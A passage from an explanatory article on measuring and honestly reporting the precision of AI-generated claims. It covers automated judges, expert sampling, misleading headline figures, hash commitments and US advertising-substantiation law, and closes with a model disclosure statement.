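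*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, 2026) develops a version that chooses the next claim from all those remaining and updates the judge as labels arrive. This version usually beat an earlier sequential method across eight datasets, but comparisons with simpler methods, including uniform sampling, showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes made results worse. Liu and colleagues adapted the robust method to their 19 question-answering systems. The adapted method beat its uniform-sampling control for 18 systems but a plain stratified sample for only four. A more complicated method should therefore be used only if it has beaten a stratified sample on past batches.

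### How much a judge can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit for judges that give yes-or-no verdicts and experts who label a uniform random sample. No unbiased method can make the experts' labels worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number, however many automated verdicts it uses. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels. A correlation of 0.5 increases the labels' value by at most a third, and a correlation of 0.7 at most roughly doubles it.

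They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right no more often than the AI system it evaluates. A judge that is right about 90% of claims can therefore at best double the value of the labels when the batch's precision is 90% or higher. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, it can at most quadruple that value. A more accurate system needs a more accurate judge. At 99% precision, a judge that is wrong about 2% of claims makes twice as many mistakes as the system.

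In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, yes-or-no judges could not double the effective number of labels except when leading models judged a much weaker one. They also report that earlier applications to language models rarely increased that number by more than 50%. Those models are now old, but the same limit applies when a new judge assesses an equally new system.

The limit matters less when checking a claim is much easier than producing it. For example, a judge that can run a supposed exploit and see whether it causes a crash may make far fewer mistakes than the model that wrote the exploit. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that the gain could then be well above a factor of two.

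### The 56 pairs of models

Besides simulating partial reviews, Choi and colleagues tested judges on MMLU-Pro and on MMMU-Pro, its companion test with images. On each benchmark, eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs. This produced nearly 470,000 judgments across the two benchmarks.

They used the judges differently from prediction-powered inference. Expert labels served only to estimate the judge's sensitivity s and false acceptance rate α, and a Rogan-Gladen correction then converted the judge's acceptance rate into an estimate of precision, θ. Their label-efficiency ratio divides the number of labels that a direct random audit needs by the number that this method needs for the same variance:

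η = θ(1 − θ)(s − α)² / [ θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α)) ]².

The judge saves labels if η is above 1, which was true for only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and none on MMMU-Pro. The best pair, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, had an η of 1.45.

When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but the ratio was only 0.25, so the judge-based estimate needed four times as many expert labels as a direct audit. A judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often, because GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. A judge that accepted 95% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones would have almost exactly the reported accuracy and ratio. It would usually be right because most answers are correct, but it would miss most of the errors, and precision depends on how many errors there are.

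Even these ratios are optimistic in assuming that the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited and that the expert labels are divided ideally between correct and incorrect claims. Experts don't know which claims are incorrect before they review them, so in a batch with 95% precision they would have to read about 1,000 random claims to find 50 incorrect ones. Choi and colleagues also compared the judges with a simple random audit, although a stratified audit would often have been a stronger baseline.

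They then added the price of running the judges. For the six efficient pairs, using the judge reduced the total cost if an expert label cost more than $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair. Reviewing a proof or a software flaw generally costs much more than that, so for most expert work the number of labels matters more than the price of the judge.

Judges can still be useful for prediction-powered inference despite these results. The judge in the 10,000-claim example has a sensitivity of 98% and a false acceptance rate of 54%, which gives a ratio of 0.57. By this measure, using the judge wastes labels, but with prediction-powered inference it made 300 labels as informative as about 380 would be without it. This is possible because a random sample of labels already provides an estimate of the share of claims that are correct. Prediction-powered inference uses the judge to refine that estimate,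 while Choi and colleagues' method uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates.

### When the judge is wrong in the wrong places

The correction is reliable only if the labeled claims are representative of the batch. Suppose half the claims concern memory errors, where the judge's acceptance rate is 2 points too high, and half concern flaws in a program's logic, where it is 15 points too high. The acceptance rate for the whole batch is then 8.5 points too high. If the experts label only memory errors, the correction will subtract only 2 points, leaving the estimate 6.5 points too high however many claims they label. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also warns that evaluations can become biased or unstable when a judge's performance is uneven, and it models the judge's error rates separately in different regions.

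A judge can also share the errors of the model that produced the claims. Models tend to rate their own outputs more favorably than others', and a model that uses a false lemma when writing a proof may accept the same lemma when judging one. Consider a very large batch with 90% precision and two judges that each accept 98% of the correct claims. One is closely related to the generating model and accepts 90% of the incorrect claims, while the other accepts 40%. The estimate is unbiased with either judge. With tuned weights and the related judge, 300 expert labels are as informative as about 306 would be without a judge, compared with about 518 for the other judge.

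Without expert labels, shared errors can be much more harmful. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge grading several better models on yes-or-no questions, where each model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. On those additional questions, the judge marks the model's correct answer wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score and the whole ranking is reversed.

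Labels that seem to come from experts may come partly from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories used in one test, and a model calibrated against those experts labeled the other 39. All the agents and judges in the study belonged to one model family. The paper acknowledges both limitations. If the labeling model makes the same mistakes as the judge, y − f is zero where it should be −1, and the correction misses those errors. The same problem can arise when experts see the judge's verdict before giving their own.

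Filtering claims with a judge makes that judge less informative about the claims that remain. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 candidates, 80% of them correct, and keeps those that a judge accepts. If the judge accepts 95% of the correct candidates and 30% of the incorrect ones, 8,200 remain, with a precision of 93%. If the same judge checks them again, it will accept nearly all of them, because it has already accepted each one. Its verdicts can't separate the 600 remaining errors from the correct claims, although it was right about 90% of the original candidates. Training has a similar effect. Fisch and colleagues warn that when developers tune a model to score well with a particular judge, that judge can stop being a good measure.

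Corrections also go out of date. If a judge was 5 points too generous last month and its developer releases a stricter version, subtracting the same 5 points will make this month's estimate too low. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that scores for single answers are likely to fluctuate more than comparisons between two answers when the judge model changes. A new generating model can also change the judge's error rates, just as it can change those of human reviewers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how long a trained judge remains useful under such changes. The team should run a single version of the judge on each whole batch, including the labeled claims, and have experts label a fresh random sample from every new batch.

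### Expert labels that aren't random

Kawano and colleagues warn that no version of the method corrects for non-random selection of the claims experts label, because the judge's average error on those claims can differ from its average error on the rest.

Suppose a judge accepted 95% of all 37,966 of Anthropic's candidate vulnerabilities, including 96.2% of the 6,376 that the security firms had reviewed. The firms accepted 94.2% of those, so subtracting the 2-point difference would give an estimate of 93%, with a very narrow interval. But if the judge's acceptance rate were 15 points too high on the unreviewed candidates, perhaps because their reports were vaguer, the true figure would be about 82%. Experts could detect that error only by reviewing a random sample of those candidates.

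## Stating the result in public

Most people who hear about a review of AI output will read only a sentence or two about it. Those sentences can mislead even when every number is accurate, usually because they describe more claims than the experts checked.

### Matching the sentence to the evidence

A random sample supports a statement about the whole batch. If experts check 59 random claims from a batch of 10,000 and find no errors, the developer can write that at least 95% of the batch is correct, with 95% confidence. So that readers don't confuse the two percentages, it can add that a batch that is less than 95% correct would pass such a check at most one time in 20. The developer should also round lower bounds down, so 94.6% becomes "at least 94%".

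If the reviewed claims were not chosen at random, the developer can report only the share of them that the experts accepted, along with the identification bounds. Any stronger result requires an assumption, which the developer should state in the same sentence so that anyone who quotes the result also quotes the assumption. If the estimate includes a correction, that sentence should also name the correction and give the uncorrected figure.

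The table applies these rules to examples from earlier sections.

| Evidence | Faithful version | Overreaching version |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | "At least 95% of the 10,000 claims in this batch are correct, with 95% confidence." | "Experts found our AI to be 100% accurate." |
| Non-random review | "Security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed (94.2%). With 31,590 still unreviewed, the valid share of all candidates could be anywhere from 15.8% to 99.0%." | "Of our AI's 37,966 findings, 94.2% are real." |
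| Non-random review with an assumption | "If at least 78% of the unreviewed candidates are valid, then at least 80% of all candidates are." | "At least 80% of the candidates are valid." |
| Random sample, corrected for reviewer error | "Experts accepted 90% of 400 random claims. Correcting for their mistakes on claims with known answers gives 88% (95% interval 82% to 94%)." | "Experts confirmed that 90% of the claims are correct." |
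| Automated judge, corrected with expert labels | "An AI judge accepted 92% of the 10,000 claims. On a random 300, it was 5 points more generous than experts, so we estimate 87% (95% interval 84% to 90%)." | "We checked all 10,000 claims, and 92% are correct." |

Most readers will take "Experts found our AI to be 100% accurate" as a claim about the system's output in general, even though a developer could defend it as a literal description of 59 reviews.

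### Common slips

A random sample can support an estimated count. In the earlier example with three strata, a precision of 88.9% means about 8,890 of the 10,000 claims are correct. Announcing 8,890 discoveries would still be wrong, because nobody knows which claims those are, and "discovery" implies that each one is new and different from the others. A non-random review doesn't support even the estimate, which is the problem with Anthropic's extrapolation to "nearly 3,900" severe vulnerabilities.

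The same Anthropic post opens with a larger number that has less support. Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found "more than ten thousand" high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. For its own scans of open-source software, Anthropic reported how many findings people had reviewed and how many they had confirmed. It gave neither number for its partners' findings and didn't explain who had rated their severity.

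Counting official identifiers is also a poor way to count discoveries. Anthropic's November dashboard lists 733, but they come from two cataloging systems, and one flaw can appear in both. A flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL even has two identifiers from the same system.

It is also a mistake to apply a rate to a later model or a different field. Anthropic's 94.2% pools findings from several Claude models, so it isn't the rate for any one of them, and it is an even weaker guide to the next model. Customers care more about future output than about an old batch, but a developer can only tell them something like "At least 95% of the previous model's batch was correct, and we have not yet tested the new model."

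Percentages also need a denominator. "95% correct" could mean 20 of 21 claims, with an exact interval from 76% to 99.9%, or 1,900 of 2,000, with an interval from about 94% to 96%.

When a report gives a denominator, readers also need to know how claims came to be included in it. The dashboard reports that Claude's severity ratings exactly match the security firms' ratings for 88% of 1,868 findings. Its counts add up to 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, and the firms agreed that 1,373 of these (96%) were that severe. In May, the firms had agreed about only 1,094 of 1,587 valid findings (69%).

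The November comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The company prioritizes severe findings, so a finding that a firm downgraded to medium is probably less likely to be included. The 96% could therefore partly result from selection, though Claude's ratings may also have improved.

Totals can also combine different standards. In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers. It used human severity ratings where it had them, and Claude's ratings for bugs it had sent to maintainers without review. Claude rated 175 of those unreviewed bugs high or critical, so up to a third of the 530 had only the model's rating. Anthropic explained this in its next sentence, but anyone quoting the total will probably leave the explanation out. Publishing separate totals would make the difference harder to omit.

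Leaving out unfinished reviews usually makes a result look better. Suppose experts draw 300 random claims, find 257 correct and 13 incorrect, and haven't finished the other 30. Dropping the 30 gives 257/270, or 95.2%. The share correct in the full sample will be between 85.7% and 95.7%, and probably below 95.2%, since claims that take a long time to check often have problems. Until the reviews are complete, the developer should report all three counts.

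### What readers need to check the claim

A reader needs the following information to check a published estimate:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The frozen batch and its size | A developer could otherwise remove bad claims later, and readers couldn't calculate the share left unreviewed. |
| The selection rule | It determines whether the result applies to the whole batch or only to the reviewed claims. |
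| Numbers selected, reviewed and pending | Readers can count the pending claims as incorrect and see how far the result falls. |
| The standard of correctness | In an earlier example, the same 100 verdicts gave anything from 70% to 94%, depending on the rule. |
| The reviewers and their funding | Readers can judge how lenient the reviewers might be and recalculate with a higher false acceptance rate. |
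| Raw counts by stratum | Readers can check the weights, or apply the results to a different mix of claims. |
| The interval method | For five correct claims out of five, the lower limit is 100% by the textbook method and 48% by an exact one. |
| The stopping rule | Stopping when the results look good makes a high figure much more likely. |
| Later corrections | Readers can tell whether a figure describes the original batch or, as after OpenAI's withdrawals, a smaller one. |

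Anthropic's dashboard supplies many of these items, including the number of candidates, the number reviewed, the meaning of "true positive" and a revision number for each snapshot. The main missing item is the rule for choosing which candidates the firms review. The dashboard rightly gives no confidence interval for the 94.2%, because the firms didn't review a random sample.

Most of this can go on a linked page, but a qualification that changes the meaning of the headline, such as "of the claims reviewed", has to be in the headline.

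### Commitments that prevent later editing

If a developer publishes its list of claims only after the review, readers can't tell whether it has changed the list. It could publish the list beforehand, but not if the claims describe vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. In that case, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the list before the review, which commits it to the contents without revealing them.

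A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-3-512, which Anthropic uses, produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct another file with the same string. A developer can therefore publish the string now and the file later, and anyone can hash the file to check that it matches.

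Hashing alone doesn't hide a short or predictable text. If a developer hashed only "claim 17: correct", a reader could hash both possible verdicts and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and keeping the number secret until the text is revealed.

On November 2, Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 entries, each with the hash of one finding's details. Until the company reports a finding to the software's maintainers, the entry shows only the hash and a commitment date. After the report, the entry also shows the finding's status, severity ratings and discovery date. The project and the type of bug appear only when the disclosure window closes. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash and date remain with a note that it was withdrawn, so readers can count the withdrawals. Every dated snapshot of the dashboard also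 comes with a hash of its data.

The ledger makes it hard for Anthropic to alter a finding's details after publishing the hash, but it doesn't show that the finding is correct, because a false report can be hashed too.

A published hash doesn't prove when Anthropic found something. The commitment dates come from the company's own records, and Anthropic acknowledges that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that a hash existed by the time someone else saved a copy of the page listing it. Depositing each hash with an independent archive would fix this.

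The ledger's biggest limitation for estimating precision is that it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. At least 30,617 of the 37,966 candidates (81%) have no entry, presumably including the 367 that the firms rejected. A reader therefore can't use the ledger to check the 94.2% or to find out whether Anthropic has removed candidates from the list.

A developer that wants to commit to a precision estimate should hash the entire list of claims, the counting rule and the sampling program before the draw. A single hash of the whole list fixes the number of claims as well as their wording. The developer could still prepare several versions of the list, hash them all and reveal only the most favorable, so the archive must publish every hash it receives. A hash cannot show which claims the developer discarded before making the list.

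### Accuracy figures in US law

In the United States, advertising an accuracy figure without evidence can be illegal even if the figure turns out to be right. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its policy statement on advertising substantiation (FTC, 1984) requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for objective claims before they publish them.

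If an advertisement claims a particular level of support, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that much. A developer that advertises "experts verified 95% of our results" must therefore have had experts verify 95% of them. When an advertisement doesn't mention any support, the evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. The company also needs evidence for any claim that consumers could reasonably take the advertisement to imply.

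Evidence gathered afterward doesn't excuse the company, although the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case and how broad an order to seek. Suppose a developer advertises 95% precision in March with nothing to support it, and a random sample in May confirms the number. The March advertisement still broke the rule, but the FTC might well decide not to pursue it.

The policy statement doesn't set a confidence level. *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, the law firm Kelley Drye's guide for companies, advises that tests be tailored to the specific claim and that their results be statistically significant at the 95% confidence level.

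The FTC applied these principles to an AI accuracy figure in its case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from generative AI. The FTC alleged that the tool's model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing content. In testing, the model correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text.

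A larger sample of academic writing would not have helped Workado. The claim needed tests on the kinds of text that customers submitted.

An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The 53% alone doesn't show that, because it covers only AI-written text. If the tool had flagged 53% of AI-written texts but only 2% of human-written ones, it would have done much better than a coin toss, though still far short of 98% accuracy. In an even mix of the two kinds of text, 96% of its flags would have been right.

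The FTC's commissioners approved the final order 3 to 0 on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detection products work, keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and file compliance reports. The order, as quoted by CyberScoop, requires the evidence when Workado first makes a claim and "each time such representation is made thereafter". A company under such an order can't keep advertising a figure after a change to its model has made the evidence for it obsolete.

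The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The FTC's announcement of the final order doesn't list this requirement, but it would be a good rule for any developer that publishes a precision estimate.

An earlier state case concerned an error rate advertised by Pieces Technologies, whose software summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software. The company claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces after an investigation found the company's accuracy metrics "likely inaccurate". Pieces agreed to report its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure that hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces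 Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the settlement wasn't financial and the company denied wrongdoing.

The advertised rate, as the Attorney General quoted it, is given per 100,000 without a unit. If the unit is one summary, then by the rule of three, experts would have to check about 300,000 random summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support the rate with 95% confidence. The independent clinician in *One note in three* took almost three minutes per flagged error. At that pace, 300,000 checks would take one person nearly seven years of full-time work. Very low error rates are therefore hard to establish by expert review alone, and a company that advertises one should explain how it measured the rate.

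The FTC has continued to bring AI cases in 2026, but mostly over other kinds of claims. In August, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over a marketing service called "Active Listening". DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the firms allegedly claimed the service could target advertisements based on conversations picked up by smart devices, when it resold email lists. DiResta also describes a proposed order against Air AI, with an $18 million judgment, over unsupported claims about earnings and product performance. Workado is the only case in DiResta's review that concerns the accuracy of an AI system's output.

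The FTC has also narrowed its approach. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, on the grounds that a tool is not illegal just because customers might misuse it. In July 2026, it requested comments on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which mainly concerns companies that secretly steer their systems away from accurate answers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* notes that the proposal does not target ordinary hallucinations.

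DiResta reports that under the proposed policy, a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely its system is to produce inaccurate outputs. An inflated precision estimate could be such a misrepresentation. The proposal also includes a warning to companies not to bury disclosures about their systems' objectives in fine print or terms of service.

These rules apply to marketing, and a precision estimate in a research paper may not count as marketing. But the same figure often ends up in a sales presentation, so it's safest to have the evidence ready before publishing it anywhere.

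### A model statement

The following statement is for an invented company, Larkfield, whose AI system extracts drug doses from clinical trial reports. The statement's lower bound combines exact limits for two strata, each using half of the 5% error allowance.

> Expert reviewers would accept at least 90% of the 4,000 claims in Larkfield's September 2026 batch, with 95% confidence. Correcting for the reviewers' mistakes on test claims lowers this figure to about 88%. Each claim states the dose of a drug tested in a clinical trial, and each comes from a different trial report. Larkfield froze the list on September 1 and deposited its SHA-3-512 hash with Eastbrook University that day. The estimate does not cover 610 claims that Larkfield's software discarded before the freeze because they failed an automatic check. Statisticians at Eastbrook used a public lottery result from September 3 as the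 seed to draw 240 of the 3,000 claims that the AI system had marked as high confidence and 160 of the other 1,000 at random. They fixed these sample sizes in advance and calculated no results until the reviews were finished. A claim counts as correct only if the drug, dose and patient group all match the trial report without any repair. Among the 240 high-confidence claims, reviewers found 234 correct and 4 incorrect, and could not decide 2. Among the other 160, they found 136 correct and 20 incorrect, and could not decide 4. No reviews are pending. Weighted by the size of each group, the estimate is 94.4% if the undecided claims count as incorrect and 95.6% if they count as correct. The lower bound counts them as incorrect and combines exact binomial limits for the two groups: 0.75 × 94.6% + 0.25 × 78.5% = 90.6%. Eastbrook chose six hospital pharmacists as reviewers, who did not see the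 AI system's confidence levels. Larkfield paid them by the hour through the university, and its contract gave it no power to delay or block publication. The reviewers also judged 80 test claims without knowing which they were, and accepted all 40 correct ones and 8 of the 40 incorrect ones. The 88% figure assumes that they accepted the same share of incorrect claims in the batch. That share is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 9% to 36%, and at 36% the bound would be about 85%. Real errors may also be harder to spot than the test errors. These results apply only to this batch. They do not cover later versions of the AI system or other kinds of documents, and they do not show how many doses the system missed. Larkfield had made no corrections as of October 20, 2026. It will list any later ones below, with dates, and leave the original figures in place.
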